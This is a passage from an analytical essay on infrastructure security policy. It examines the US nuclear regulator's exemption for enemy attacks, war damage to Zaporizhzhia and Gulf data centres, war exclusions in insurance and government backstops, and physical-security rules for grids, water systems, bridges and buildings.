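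The AEC also observed that a reactor's ordinary safety features, such as its massive containment and rapid shutdown systems, would be useful in an attack even though nobody had designed them for one. Chester and Chester (1970) treated the Turkey Point reactor as a civil-defence problem and asked whether it would add to the casualties of a nuclear attack on the area. It could do so only if the weapon promptly released a large share of the radioactive material in the core. After testing scale models of the pressure vessel and its shielding with high explosives, they concluded that this would take essentially a direct hit. With the missiles of the time, an enemy would have had to use so many weapons on one reactor that the attack made little sense.

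*Civil Defense Implications of the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Chester and Chester, 1976) considered a large nuclear war in the year 2000 and found that an enemy would gain little militarily by hitting reactors to increase the fallout.

Both studies are reassuring about nuclear war, where the weapons would do so much harm that a damaged reactor might add little. But in a conventional attack, a release from the reactor could cause most of the harm. The 1970 result also depended on missiles being inaccurate, and they became far more accurate while the Turkey Point reactors were running. Siegel had warned against judging the next forty years by the conditions of 1967. And a study of broken pressure vessels doesn't show what happens when a reactor loses electricity and cooling for weeks, the danger the war in Ukraine has made familiar.

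### What the state promises

The AEC's second reason combines a claim about who will defend a plant with a claim about who will bear the loss.

Leaving air defence to the armed forces makes sense. One system can protect a city and its reactors, hospitals and pumping stations, and few people would want electricity companies to operate their own missiles. The armed forces can also deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which a plant owner can't do.

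A general duty to defend the country doesn't guarantee protection for any particular site. In wartime, commanders don't have enough forces to protect every place that needs it. *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, a RAND study by Kane, Webber and colleagues, describes a hypothetical campaign in which a foreign state invades an American ally and attacks infrastructure in the United States to delay a response. The president calls the National Guard of Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia into federal service. Governors of the worst-hit states resist because they want their Guard units to help local emergency services. Kane and colleagues conclude that such attacks would quickly strain national defence resources and that the country is unprepared for them. Their scenario can't show how likely this is, but it shows how federal service and local emergency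 work could compete for the same soldiers.

This division of labour works only if the government knows which sites depend on military protection, has forces close enough to provide it, and tells owners how much to expect. 10 CFR 50.13 requires none of this, and a plant owner can comply fully without asking whether any air-defence unit is assigned to defend the plant.

The AEC's claim about the burden is weaker. When it adopted the rule, it called enemy attack "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole". Taxpayers across the country share the cost of the armed forces, but if an attack released radiation at Turkey Point, it would be people in southern Florida who lost their health and homes. The rest of the country would share that loss only if it compensated them.

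### Secrecy and the survival of the industry

Secrecy is the weakest of the three reasons. It is a good argument against discussing enemy weapons in a public hearing, but a regulator can use secret information without publishing it, as the NRC now does with the details of the design basis threat.

The court argued persuasively that the duty it had in mind would stifle the industry. Judge McGowan wrote that Congress hadn't expected an applicant to show that a plant would be "invulnerable" to whatever a foreign enemy might have in 1984. Nobody could show that for a reactor, a dam or a chemical works. Congress plainly wanted nuclear power, so it can't have meant to require such proof.

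But a smaller duty would not have ended the industry. An owner could store diesel for thirty days instead of seven, or put backup systems far enough apart that one explosion wouldn't destroy them all. The NRC's 2009 rule on aircraft impacts required something similar. The AEC also had a conflict of interest in judging what the industry could bear, because it then had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* explains that Congress ended this dual role in 1974.

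### Enemies who don't declare themselves

The exemption depends on whether the attacker is an enemy of the United States, which a guard can't tell by sight. According to Deinken, a licensing appeal board avoided this problem in 1974 by applying the exemption to all attackers, whatever their allegiance or motive, so designers didn't have to consider any malevolent attack. Owners still had to provide some security, but they added fences, locks and alarms later, when it was too late to choose a safer layout.

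The NRC's first design basis threat for reactors, in 1977, brought attackers other than foreign militaries back into scope, at least for guards and barriers. In practice it also covers some agents of foreign states, because a guard force that can defeat a given number of trained attackers can do so whoever sent them. The exemption affects protection only when a foreign state sends more people or heavier weapons than the design basis threat includes. The exemption would be clearer if it were written as a limit on capability.

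The attacker's identity still affects who responds and who pays, but it may take a long time to establish. In Kane and colleagues' scenario, an extremist group calling itself Nightfall urges its followers to attack electrical substations near Washington. Three attacks leave 500,000 people without power for about two days. American intelligence and security agencies later announce with "high confidence" that a foreign government invented the group, but real extremists then start claiming the attacks.

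The attacker's identity isn't always clear, even in open war. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) reports that the IAEA confirmed the electrician's death without naming an attacker, while Russia's state nuclear corporation blamed Ukraine.

### A nuclear plant on the front line

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, where the electrician worked, is the longest test so far of what happens to a nuclear plant when an army arrives. It has six reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and each side has since accused the other of endangering it, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). No private guard force could have kept an invading army out.

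All six reactors are in cold shutdown and produce no electricity, but the plant still needs electricity to run the pumps that cool its fuel. By late November 2026, the plant had lost all outside power 28 times, or about once every two months since the invasion began.

The latest loss came on 25 November, when the plant's only remaining power line failed, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically, and that staff later shut down two of them, turned off the site heating and stopped most of the cooling pumps to save fuel. The coolant slowly warmed but stayed within its normal limits, and staff planned to restart pumps from time to time to keep it there. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more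 than ten days.

The AEC's remark about ordinary safety features holds up well here. Those generators, installed for storms and equipment failures, have kept the fuel cool through a war. The shutdown also helps, because a reactor that stopped years ago gives off far less heat than one that has just stopped.

But generators need fuel, and designers of emergency power usually assume that lorries can deliver more and that crews can repair the power line. During an outage that began on 20 August, the IAEA warned that the plant could lose all power within about ten days (World Nuclear News, *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*, 2026). Military activity had already prevented a diesel delivery planned for May, and the plant's operators said shelling had closed the access roads. Staff brought in several dozen tonnes from two nearby stores. The same fighting had cut the power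 line, delayed its repair and blocked the fuel. A safety engineer might have treated these three failures as independent.

Damage far from the plant also affected its power supply. In June 2026 workers finished repairing the plant's main power line, but the plant couldn't use it because of damage to a substation 100 kilometres away, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). An owner could not have prevented this by fortifying everything inside the fence.

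Restoring outside power to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has taken diplomacy, because neither army could do it alone. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) credits a local ceasefire arranged by the IAEA with ending the August outage. A ninth ceasefire took effect on 5 December, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026) reports that, according to the plant's Russian-controlled management, outside power returned that evening.

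The AEC's argument did not account for this kind of protection, in which a third party persuades both armies to stop shooting for a few days. International law offers another kind through a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations when those attacks could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. *Destruction of Nuclear Energy Facilities in War* likewise proposes legal restraint alongside physical measures. Legal limits cost an owner nothing, but they work only while commanders respect them, and the fighting around Zaporizhzhia has repeatedly cut power lines that the plant needs to stay safe.

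### Shelters for Ukraine's substations

Russia has also attacked Ukraine's electricity grid since 2022, and Ukraine has responded by physically protecting civilian equipment against military weapons, which the AEC's first reason would seem to rule out. Ukraine has concentrated on large transformers, which are expensive and slow to replace.

The protection comes in three levels. Sandbags and wire cages filled with stone stop flying fragments. Concrete shelters are meant to withstand attack drones. Much heavier structures are meant to withstand some missiles, but they cost far more and Ukraine has built far fewer of them. Ukrainian officials credit the two lighter levels with saving many transformers, but they commissioned the work, so they aren't neutral judges. A shelter over a transformer also leaves the lines and switches around it exposed.

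The break-even formula shows why countries usually build such shelters only in wartime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shelter costs $1 million a year, that losing a transformer would cost $40 million, and that the shelter cuts an attacker's chance of destroying the transformer from 0.8 to 0.3. The shelter then prevents an average of $20 million in losses per attack, so it breaks even at one attack in 20 years. Few American or French utilities expect Russian drones that often. A Ukrainian utility that expects one attack a year would avoid $20 million in expected annual losses by spending $1 million a year.

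Whether protection against a military weapon is practicable depends on the weapon and on the likelihood of war, and both change during the life of a substation. A utility that waits for a war before building shelters will spend the first months without them, but one that builds early may pay for decades of protection it never uses. Designers can reduce that cost by leaving enough space for a shelter to be added later and making the foundations strong enough to support it.

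### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, commercial cloud computing became a military target. Iran, responding to an American and Israeli military campaign, launched drones at Gulf states that host American bases. Drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged equipment there. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

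AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that one fire or power failure shouldn't disable two zones. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones. This design works well against accidents, but in Bahrain the March strike disrupted one zone, a second went down in April, and the whole region went offline. AWS said in September that the damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. It could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates.

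Most customers in both regions had already moved elsewhere by then, using backups where they had them. Customers could not have stopped the drones, but those with a copy in another country lost some time and money, while those who had stored their data only in the affected region lost the data.

Iran made a larger claim in July, when its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Markovic attributes the damage to drones, so the missile claim comes only from Iran.

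### Why insurers exclude war

An owner who can't resist an attack might still insure against it, but most property policies exclude war because it can destroy many insured buildings at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings worth $1 million each, and each has a one per cent chance of burning down in a year. The insurer should expect about 100 fires a year, costing $100 million. If the fires are independent, there will hardly ever be more than 130. Now suppose that the only danger is a war that comes once a century and destroys every building. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer must pay $10 billion at once, which is a hundred years of premiums. If it had collected premiums for only thirty years, it would go bankrupt.

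British insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage to property on land, after the Spanish Civil War had shown what bombing could do to cities. After bombs fell on Britain, the government took on this risk through the War Damage Act of 1941. Owners of land and buildings had to pay contributions, and the state compensated those whose property was damaged. This spread the loss across the country, an arrangement the AEC later took for granted.

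### Merck and NotPetya

The exclusion is harder to apply to a computer virus than to a bombed warehouse. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not recover the data. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The American drug company Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion.

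Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to computers and data. Some of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that an attack by the Russian state on Ukraine was hostile action, whatever tool it used.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The appeals court reasoned that the exclusion applied only where military action was involved, and didn't cover malware delivered through accounting software to a company with no part in any war. Insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept the old wording. The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

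Merck was far from the fighting and wasn't the intended target, so the result is fair. It also gave insurers a strong reason to rewrite their policies.

### Lloyd's cyber-war clauses

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share large or unusual risks, had already begun to do so. In August 2022 it told its insurers that from the end of March 2023 their standalone cyber policies must exclude war and, at least, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide which state, if any, was responsible.

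The market's trade body publishes model clauses for this purpose. One of the more generous, LMA5567, keeps cover for many state-backed attacks. Broadly, it excludes cyber operations that form part of a war and those that seriously damage a country's essential services, but it still covers a customer's computers outside the damaged country. It would probably cover a foreign government's attack on one city's pumping station, but probably not an attack by the same people with the same software that stopped water and power across the country.

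The insurance therefore becomes less reliable as the disaster grows because, as with the 10,000 buildings, an insurer can pay for one pumping station but not for all of them at once. A cyber policy protects a utility that is attacked on its own, but not one caught in a national emergency.

Deciding who was responsible can also delay payment for months. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) discusses an American indictment of 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards for breaking into companies. The article suggests that cyber policies should probably cover such intrusions, but warns that claims can still stall over attribution or because a company's policies exclude different things.

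### Government backstops

Some governments pay for losses that private insurers won't cover. Such a scheme, called a backstop, can spread the losses from one bad year over decades because a state can borrow and tax. But the best-known backstops cover terrorism, and several exclude war.

| Scheme | Terrorism or sabotage | War |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (American reactor accidents) | Pays, if the sabotage isn't an act of war | Doesn't pay |
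| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (American businesses) | Shares insurers' losses once the Treasury certifies the attack | Doesn't pay for attacks in a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation |
| Pool Re (British commercial property) | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Israel's state compensation fund | Pays for direct physical damage | Pays for direct physical damage |

Siegel cited the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to compensate the public after a reactor accident through private insurance and government money. A congressional committee had expected the act to cover sabotage that wasn't an act of war, which suggested to Siegel that Congress had enemies in mind. The D.C. Circuit found this "very slender support", because the damage the government will pay for needn't match the threats an owner must design against.

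That is legally correct. It also means that when a foreign state attacks a plant, the owner may have had no duty to resist the attack and the compensation scheme may not pay. Whether a family living nearby receives anything could depend on whether officials classify the attackers as saboteurs or soldiers.

The American terrorism scheme has a different weakness. The government only shares losses that an insurer has agreed to pay, and a company's policy may exclude undeclared wars as well as declared ones. The scheme's own war exception is narrower, and few modern conflicts would trigger it because Congress hasn't declared war since 1942. British insurers also struggle to separate terrorism from war, and the problem drew their attention again in autumn 2026 after the arrest described in Insurance Business' *Iranian national arrested in UK over RAF incident* (2026).

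Israel's fund comes closest to the AEC's idea of a shared risk. The country has faced frequent attacks on civilian property, and taxpayers there accept that the state should repair it. Countries that expect wars to happen abroad have had less reason to set up such a fund, and creating one after an attack would take time that victims may not have.

### Recovery instead of resistance

Owners who can neither resist an attack nor insure against it can still prepare to recover. For many kinds of infrastructure, this preparation is the best use of money against an out-of-scope attacker because it also helps after storms, fires and ordinary breakdowns.

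A new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, while a crew can install a spare from a nearby store in weeks. Suppose a spare costs $500,000 a year to keep and reduces the loss from a destroyed transformer from $100 million to $20 million. It breaks even if it replaces a destroyed transformer once every 160 years, whatever the cause. If ordinary faults already destroy one every 200 years, attacks need to add only one loss every 800 years for the spare to break even. For a shelter that protects only against drones, the losses prevented from drone attacks must cover the whole cost.

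Owners can share the expense. American utilities have run a programme since 2006 in which members keep spare transformers and must sell them to any member that needs them after an attack. The obligation applies only when terrorists have disabled a substation and the president has declared an emergency. If the president called a deniable attack by a foreign state something other than terrorism, members would not be obliged to sell, and the utility that was attacked would have to rely on their goodwill.

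Recovering from an attack has limits that resisting one doesn't. A store of five spares is enough for a gang that attacks one substation, but a military can destroy twenty substations and then return to destroy the replacements. Repair crews at Zaporizhzhia have often had to wait for a local ceasefire before working on the power lines. Backup supplies also run down during long repairs, and Kane and colleagues note that many hospitals, airports and similar facilities have backup power designed for no more than 48 hours.

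Owners of water supplies, ordinary factories and most computing can reasonably leave armies out of scope and spend on recovery, since a utility can replace a pump and a company with a foreign backup can restore its files. But nobody can undo a death or quickly clean up a large area of radioactive contamination, so a reactor's owner has to be able to recover before any radioactive release. That requires more fuel for the generators, spare pumps and the ability to shut down early when war approaches.

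### Who is left uncovered

Residents near a nuclear plant have the largest uncovered risk. Standard American home insurance excludes war and nuclear accidents, and the Price-Anderson Act excludes acts of war, so after a military attack residents would depend on Congress to vote them money. Fallout crosses borders, and people in neighbouring countries would be worse off because they have no vote in the country that chose the plant's protection. They could demand reparations from the attacker, but might wait decades for them.

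Customers of damaged infrastructure are the next most exposed. A bakery without electricity or a bank without its cloud provider may lose a lot of money without suffering physical damage, and many insurance policies cover lost income only when there is such damage. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) finds that three financial regulators have each responded differently to the danger of data-centre failures, and that none has settled who pays when a facility goes offline. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports research by the insurance broker Howden, which found that risks from war, natural disasters and liability are building up together around data centres in ways that separate insurance programmes miss.

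Owners lose buildings and equipment, but they can often absorb the loss better than their neighbours or customers can. A large company can buy special war insurance for some assets, spread its sites across several countries and write contracts that limit what it owes customers. A regulated utility may recover part of its loss by raising bills for the same households that went without power.

The AEC was right that a power company can't be expected to defeat an air force. But it could have attached conditions to the exemption, such as a named military command responsible for each site, several weeks of emergency supplies, and a public fund to compensate neighbours for attacks by either saboteurs or soldiers.

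## Where power, water, bridges and buildings draw the line

The NRC describes an attacker and makes every reactor owner prepare for it. Most other civil works have no such description. Their regulators and owners usually decide which sites matter most before asking who might attack them. For ordinary buildings, nobody has to consider attackers.

### Metcalf and the American rule for substations

Early on 16 April 2013, gunfire damaged the Metcalf electrical substation near San Jose, California. CPUC's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), a presentation from the state's utility regulator, lists 13 damaged transformers, four damaged circuit breakers and a restoration cost of $15.4 million. No customers lost power, because demand was low at that hour and grid operators could bring in electricity from elsewhere. Repairs took 27 days, according to Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California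 in 2013*.

The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), at first played the attack down as vandalism. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014) reported that Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) at the time of the attack, later called it terrorism and said it could easily have been disastrous. A $250,000 reward had led to no arrests by the following year, so the dispute remained unsettled. The motive hardly matters to a designer, because the attackers showed they could disable a major substation.

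PG&E promised to spend $100 million over three years to harden its critical sites, partly by building a wall around Metcalf. Utility Dive reports that somebody still cut through the Metcalf fence in 2014 and stole saws, drills and other construction equipment.

FERC regulates the American transmission grid but doesn't write its reliability standards. It can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, to write one, then approve or reject the result. In March 2014 FERC ordered a standard on physical security, and in November it approved the first version of CIP-014. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls Metcalf a turning point for the sector.

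NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the latest version, sets out a simple test that an owner first applies to each substation. Any transmission substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more advances to the next stage. One between 200 and 499 kilovolts advances if it connects to at least three others and its lines together score more than 3,000 points. A line below 300 kilovolts scores 700 points and a line above that scores 1,300. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800 and is excluded, but a fifth line would raise its score to 3,500 and include it. Substations that are essential to a nuclear plant or to the grid's operating limits also advance.

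The owner then simulates the loss of each remaining substation to see whether it could make the grid unstable, split it in an uncontrolled way or start a cascade, in which each failure overloads the next piece of equipment. The effect has to occur within an interconnection, one of the few huge networks in North America that each run at a single synchronized frequency. The owner must decide how much lost generation or demand would be unacceptable, but a blackout confined to one county is unlikely to reach a limit chosen for such a large network.

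Only substations that fail this simulation, and the control centres that run them, need a security plan. Only then does the owner consider attackers, based on the site's features, warnings from the authorities, and the frequency, proximity and severity of past attacks on similar sites. An outside reviewer then checks this evaluation and the plan. The owner can reject the reviewer's advice but must record why.

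Because NERC sets no design basis threat, the owners of two identical substations may prepare for different attackers. Giving weight to past attacks has the same weakness as EPA's default likelihoods for water systems.

### Moore County and the review that followed

On 3 December 2022, gunfire damaged two smaller substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and left 45,000 people without power, according to MeriTalk. RTO Insider reported, when more than 33,000 customers were still without power, that the utility, Duke Energy, expected some outages to last until Thursday, five days after the attack. Duke restored power to everyone after about four days. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen equipment lost power, and the state's medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide.

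On Christmas Day, two men cut off power to more than 14,000 customers near Tacoma, Washington. Prosecutors said the men caused at least $3 million in damage and had cut the power so they could burgle a shop in the dark.

The Congressional Research Service (2023) observed that the substations in both cases had little physical security. The Moore County sites fell below the threshold for CIP-014 to apply. Less than two weeks after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to review the standard.

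NERC decided not to change the criteria. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from the operator of Ontario's grid, explains that NERC still thought them appropriate but had found owners assessing risk inconsistently, sometimes without enough technical study to support their decisions. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Conference Addresses Security Challenges* reported that panellists at an August 2023 conference opposed mandatory minimum security rules for critical sites. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), a campaign group, told FERC that an upgrade was long overdue and that the choice of substations should be based on the models regional grid operators use to plan and run the network.

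FERC (2026) approved the new version on 10 September 2026. Owners will have to document their method and simulate both the immediate disturbance and the state the grid settles into. They must also consider neighbouring substations together, which in the 2025 draft meant any within 1,500 feet of each other, fence to fence. This partly corrects the mistake of treating failures as independent, since one group of attackers could easily reach neighbouring sites. But the new version still would not cover a site like those in Moore County.

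A rough calculation with invented figures supports FERC. Suppose a four-day blackout costs each of 45,000 customers $100 a day, or $18 million in total, and that better protection costs $200,000 a year and cuts an attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points. The protection would pay for itself if the substation faced one attempt every 45 years. If the country had 5,000 similar substations, protecting them all would make sense only if attackers made about 110 such attempts a year, and blackouts like Moore County's are far rarer than that. A cascading blackout can cost far more. The one that began by accident in Ohio in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, by official estimates.

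The weak point in this argument is that each owner studies the loss of only one site, or of close neighbours, at a time. Several substations that are each harmless to lose alone could still matter a great deal if they failed on the same night. Attackers also target sites that meet the test. In February 2023 the FBI charged two people with planning to attack substations around Baltimore, and Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* notes that those sites appear to be subject to the standard.

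Congress also limited FERC's authority over reliability to the bulk grid and left local distribution to the states. In 2014, after Metcalf, California passed a law that led its regulator to set security rules for local substations.

### The Berlin arson and the German law

An attack in Berlin three years later was similar in scale to the one in Moore County. On 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge over the Teltow Canal in the south-west of the city, cutting power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Heating and internet services also failed, and city authorities blamed left-wing extremists, according to Gulf Today's *Berlin power outage affecting 45,000 homes blamed on ‘politically motivated’ attack* (2026).

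OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), from a Warsaw research institute, reports that the blackout affected about 100,000 people, including residents of 74 care homes. It was the city's longest power cut since 1945. About 40 soldiers joined the relief effort, and the city agreed to cover hotel bills. The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, restored supply within 100 hours with a temporary repair, but in *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) it expected the permanent work to last until the end of the year. Berlin had a warning, because arsonists had cut off about 50,000 customers in another district four months earlier.

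Germany was already preparing a law on physical protection before the January fire. A 2022 European Union directive on the resilience of critical entities requires governments to identify essential providers in sectors such as energy, transport and water. Those providers must assess natural and man-made risks, including terrorism and sabotage, and take appropriate and proportionate measures. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law. The German government sent its bill to the upper house in October 2025, a year late.

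The resulting act, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, took effect on 17 March 2026. Schmidt (2026) describes it as Germany's first minimum standards for physical protection across all sectors, after decades of regulation focused on computer security. According to PwC, operators of critical facilities must analyse their risks within nine months of registering, have a resilience plan within ten, and report disruptions within 24 hours. As under the American grid standard, operators have no official description of how many attackers to expect or what they might bring.

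The main dispute was over which facilities count. The act generally covers those that supply at least 500,000 people. The newspaper junge Welt reported that the federal states wanted 150,000, and that Thuringia's interior minister complained that the higher figure didn't suit a state with a lot of infrastructure and few people. The threshold stayed, but parliament let the government designate further facilities with the states' consent. PwC Legal (2026) reports that a first draft of the detailed ordinance began to circulate on 26 May.

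The Berlin fire affected too few people to reach either threshold. But the grid as a whole supplies the city, and Germany's older computer-security rules treat a distribution grid as one facility. If the new ordinance does the same, the operator will have to consider its cable bridges, and how much it must do about each will depend on what is proportionate.

Counting people also ignores how long an outage lasts. In Berlin, 100,000 people lost electricity for roughly four and a half days, or about 450,000 person-days. If a facility that supplies 500,000 people fails for six hours, they lose 125,000 person-days, less than a third as much. A threshold based on people multiplied by the likely repair time would reflect the harm better, but somebody would have to estimate the repair time.

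### What American water utilities must assess

Water utilities face a much lower threshold and a much lighter duty. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which led EPA to publish its default likelihoods, covers systems that serve more than 3,300 people. A utility that sells water to smaller systems must count their customers too. Roughly four fifths of community systems still fall below the threshold, but they serve less than a tenth of the population.

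Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 300i–2* requires a water utility's assessment of "malevolent acts and natural hazards" to cover the resilience of nearly everything the utility owns, including pipes, barriers, water sources, treatment plants, storage tanks and computer systems. It must also cover how the utility monitors its system, handles its money and stores its chemicals. An attacker might interrupt the supply of chemicals or release them.

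The utility must certify an emergency response plan within six months of certifying the assessment. The plan must include ways to improve physical and computer security, ways to detect a deliberate act, and equipment or procedures to reduce its effects, such as an alternative source of water.

Congress didn't say which malevolent acts a utility must withstand. EPA supplies default likelihoods but, according to EPA's *America's Water Infrastructure Act*, doesn't require utilities to use any particular standard. A utility could assess its risks, conclude that sabotage is too unlikely to justify a new fence, certify that it has done the assessment, and comply fully.

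EPA does not routinely check the reasoning either. A 2002 law, passed after the September 11 attacks, required utilities to send EPA a copy of their vulnerability assessments, but now they send only a certificate. This has the benefit of not storing the weak points of utilities nationwide in one place, but it also means that nobody can compare the assessments and notice, for example, that half the utilities in a region depend on the same supplier.

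The 2002 law focused on terrorism and other intentional acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* describes how Congress later widened the duty to resilience against all hazards, including a quick return to normal after an interruption. The change favours measures such as a second well, which is as useful after a flood as after sabotage, but such measures help less with contamination.

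### Ranking bridges

American bridge owners also start from consequences, but they have to choose among far more structures, because the country has more than 600,000 road bridges. In 2003 an expert panel convened by federal and state highway officials estimated that losing any one of about 1,000 bridges and tunnels could cause substantial casualties and economic disruption. It advised owners to rank their structures and protect the most important first.

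The panel described a score with three parts:

priority = importance × likelihood of attack × vulnerability

Importance includes replacement cost, the regional economy, evacuation routes, military use and symbolic value. Likelihood depends on how visible the bridge is, how easily people can reach it and whether anyone has threatened it. Vulnerability combines the expected damage, closure time and casualties. Each part comes from weighted ratings, so the result is a ranking rather than a probability.

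Suppose a famous suspension bridge scores 0.9 for importance, 0.5 for likelihood and 0.4 for vulnerability, which multiply to 0.18. A plainer bridge scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.20 and put it first. The plainer bridge may well deserve the money if a simple measure would help it. But the ranking doesn't include the cost of that measure, so an owner needs a second calculation before spending anything. The ranking also leaves out the possibility that attackers will switch to another target once one is protected.

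The American design specification for highway bridges leaves the owner to decide which attacks to consider. It advises owners to consider the social and economic effects of losing the bridge, the alternative routes and the needs of defence, and to study the vulnerability of any bridge they judge critical. The owner should then set the size and location of the threat for the engineers to use.

For ship collisions, the same specification limits the yearly chance of collapse to one in 10,000 for a critical bridge and one in 1,000 for a typical bridge. Engineers can estimate this chance from the size, speed and number of passing ships, but no similar traffic count exists for attackers. An accident can have consequences as severe as an attack. A container ship accidentally destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, killing six workers, and Maryland expects the replacement to cost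 more than $4 billion.

### What ordinary building codes leave out

Engineers who design blocks of flats or offices normally don't consider attackers. The European standard for accidental loads, EN 1991-1-7, published in 2006, covers vehicle impacts and indoor gas explosions. It doesn't specifically deal with external explosions, warfare or terrorism.

ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for structural loads, draws the line a little less strictly. Its commentary lists sabotage, accidents and misuse among the events that could start a collapse. It also explains that an ordinary structure can't practically be made to survive a severe abnormal load on a large part of it. It therefore calls for precautions that limit the spread of damage, and doesn't specify an explosive charge or number of attackers to design against.

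Leaving attackers out of a building code is reasonable for most buildings, as Mueller and Stewart's estimate for a typical office suggests. A code applies to every new building in its area, including the millions that terrorists will never target.

A separate standard, ASCE 59, covers how to protect buildings against accidental or malicious explosions, including how to choose a threat, set the level of protection, calculate loads and test components. It applies when an owner, a government client or a local authority decides to use it. An embassy or a federal courthouse may therefore be designed to withstand a specified bomb while the office block across the street is not, even though an attack on its neighbour may badly damage the office block.

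Britain has recently brought more owners into the decision. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 followed a campaign by the mother of one of the 22 people killed in the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. From 2027 at the earliest, those in charge of public premises where at least 200 people may gather will need procedures for evacuating people or keeping them safe inside. Where at least 800 may gather, they will also have to reduce the building's vulnerability as far as "reasonably practicable", a phrase also used in British safety law. Smaller venues won't have to alter their buildings.

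### Robustness without a named attacker

Robustness is a structure's ability to suffer local damage without losing a much larger part. An engineer can design for it without knowing whether a lorry, a gas leak or a bomb will cause the damage. It is an ordinary building's main protection against attack, though most of the rules for it began with an accident.

In May 1968 a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a new tower block in east London, blew out the walls that held up the corner above. The flats above fell, and their weight brought down the corner below them to the ground. Four people died. Britain then changed its building regulations so that the failure of one part of a tall building would not bring down everything above and below it.

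European engineers now have several ways to achieve this. They can tie floors, beams and columns together so that loads can take another path. They can check by calculation that the building would stand if any one column or section of wall were removed. EN 1991-1-7 suggests limiting the resulting damage to 15 per cent of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. If removing a column would do more damage than that, they can make the column strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, about the weight of three and a half tonnes on each square metre. That figure comes from the investigation of Ronan Point.

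The check by removal can require beams to resist much more bending than ordinary design does. If a column between two six-metre beams disappears, the beams have to span twelve metres. Bending in a simple beam grows with the square of the span, so it quadruples under the same load. ASCE 7 reduces the load for this check because losing a column is rare and a building is seldom full when it happens. Suppose the floor itself weighs 4 kilonewtons per square metre and people and furniture could add 3. The ordinary design load is 1.2 × 4 + 1.6 × 3 = 9.6 kilonewtons per square metre, while the load after losing a column is 1.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.3. The bending is then 4 × 6.3 / 9.6, or about 2.6 times the ordinary design value. Engineers get the extra resistance by joining beams firmly, letting steel stretch and letting the floor hang like a net from the columns on either side.

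The 1995 Oklahoma City bomb destroyed only a few columns of the federal building, but a large beam they supported then failed, and about half of the building collapsed. The collapse caused most of the 168 deaths. Investigators for the Federal Emergency Management Agency concluded that reinforcing details already common in earthquake zones would have prevented much of the collapse, for perhaps one or two per cent of the cost of construction.

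Designers who aim for robustness still assume a limit on what an attacker can do. A building that can lose one column isn't designed for an attacker who destroys four, so the standard in effect limits the attack without describing it. Grid operators make the same kind of choice when they run the network to survive the loss of any single major component, whatever the cause.

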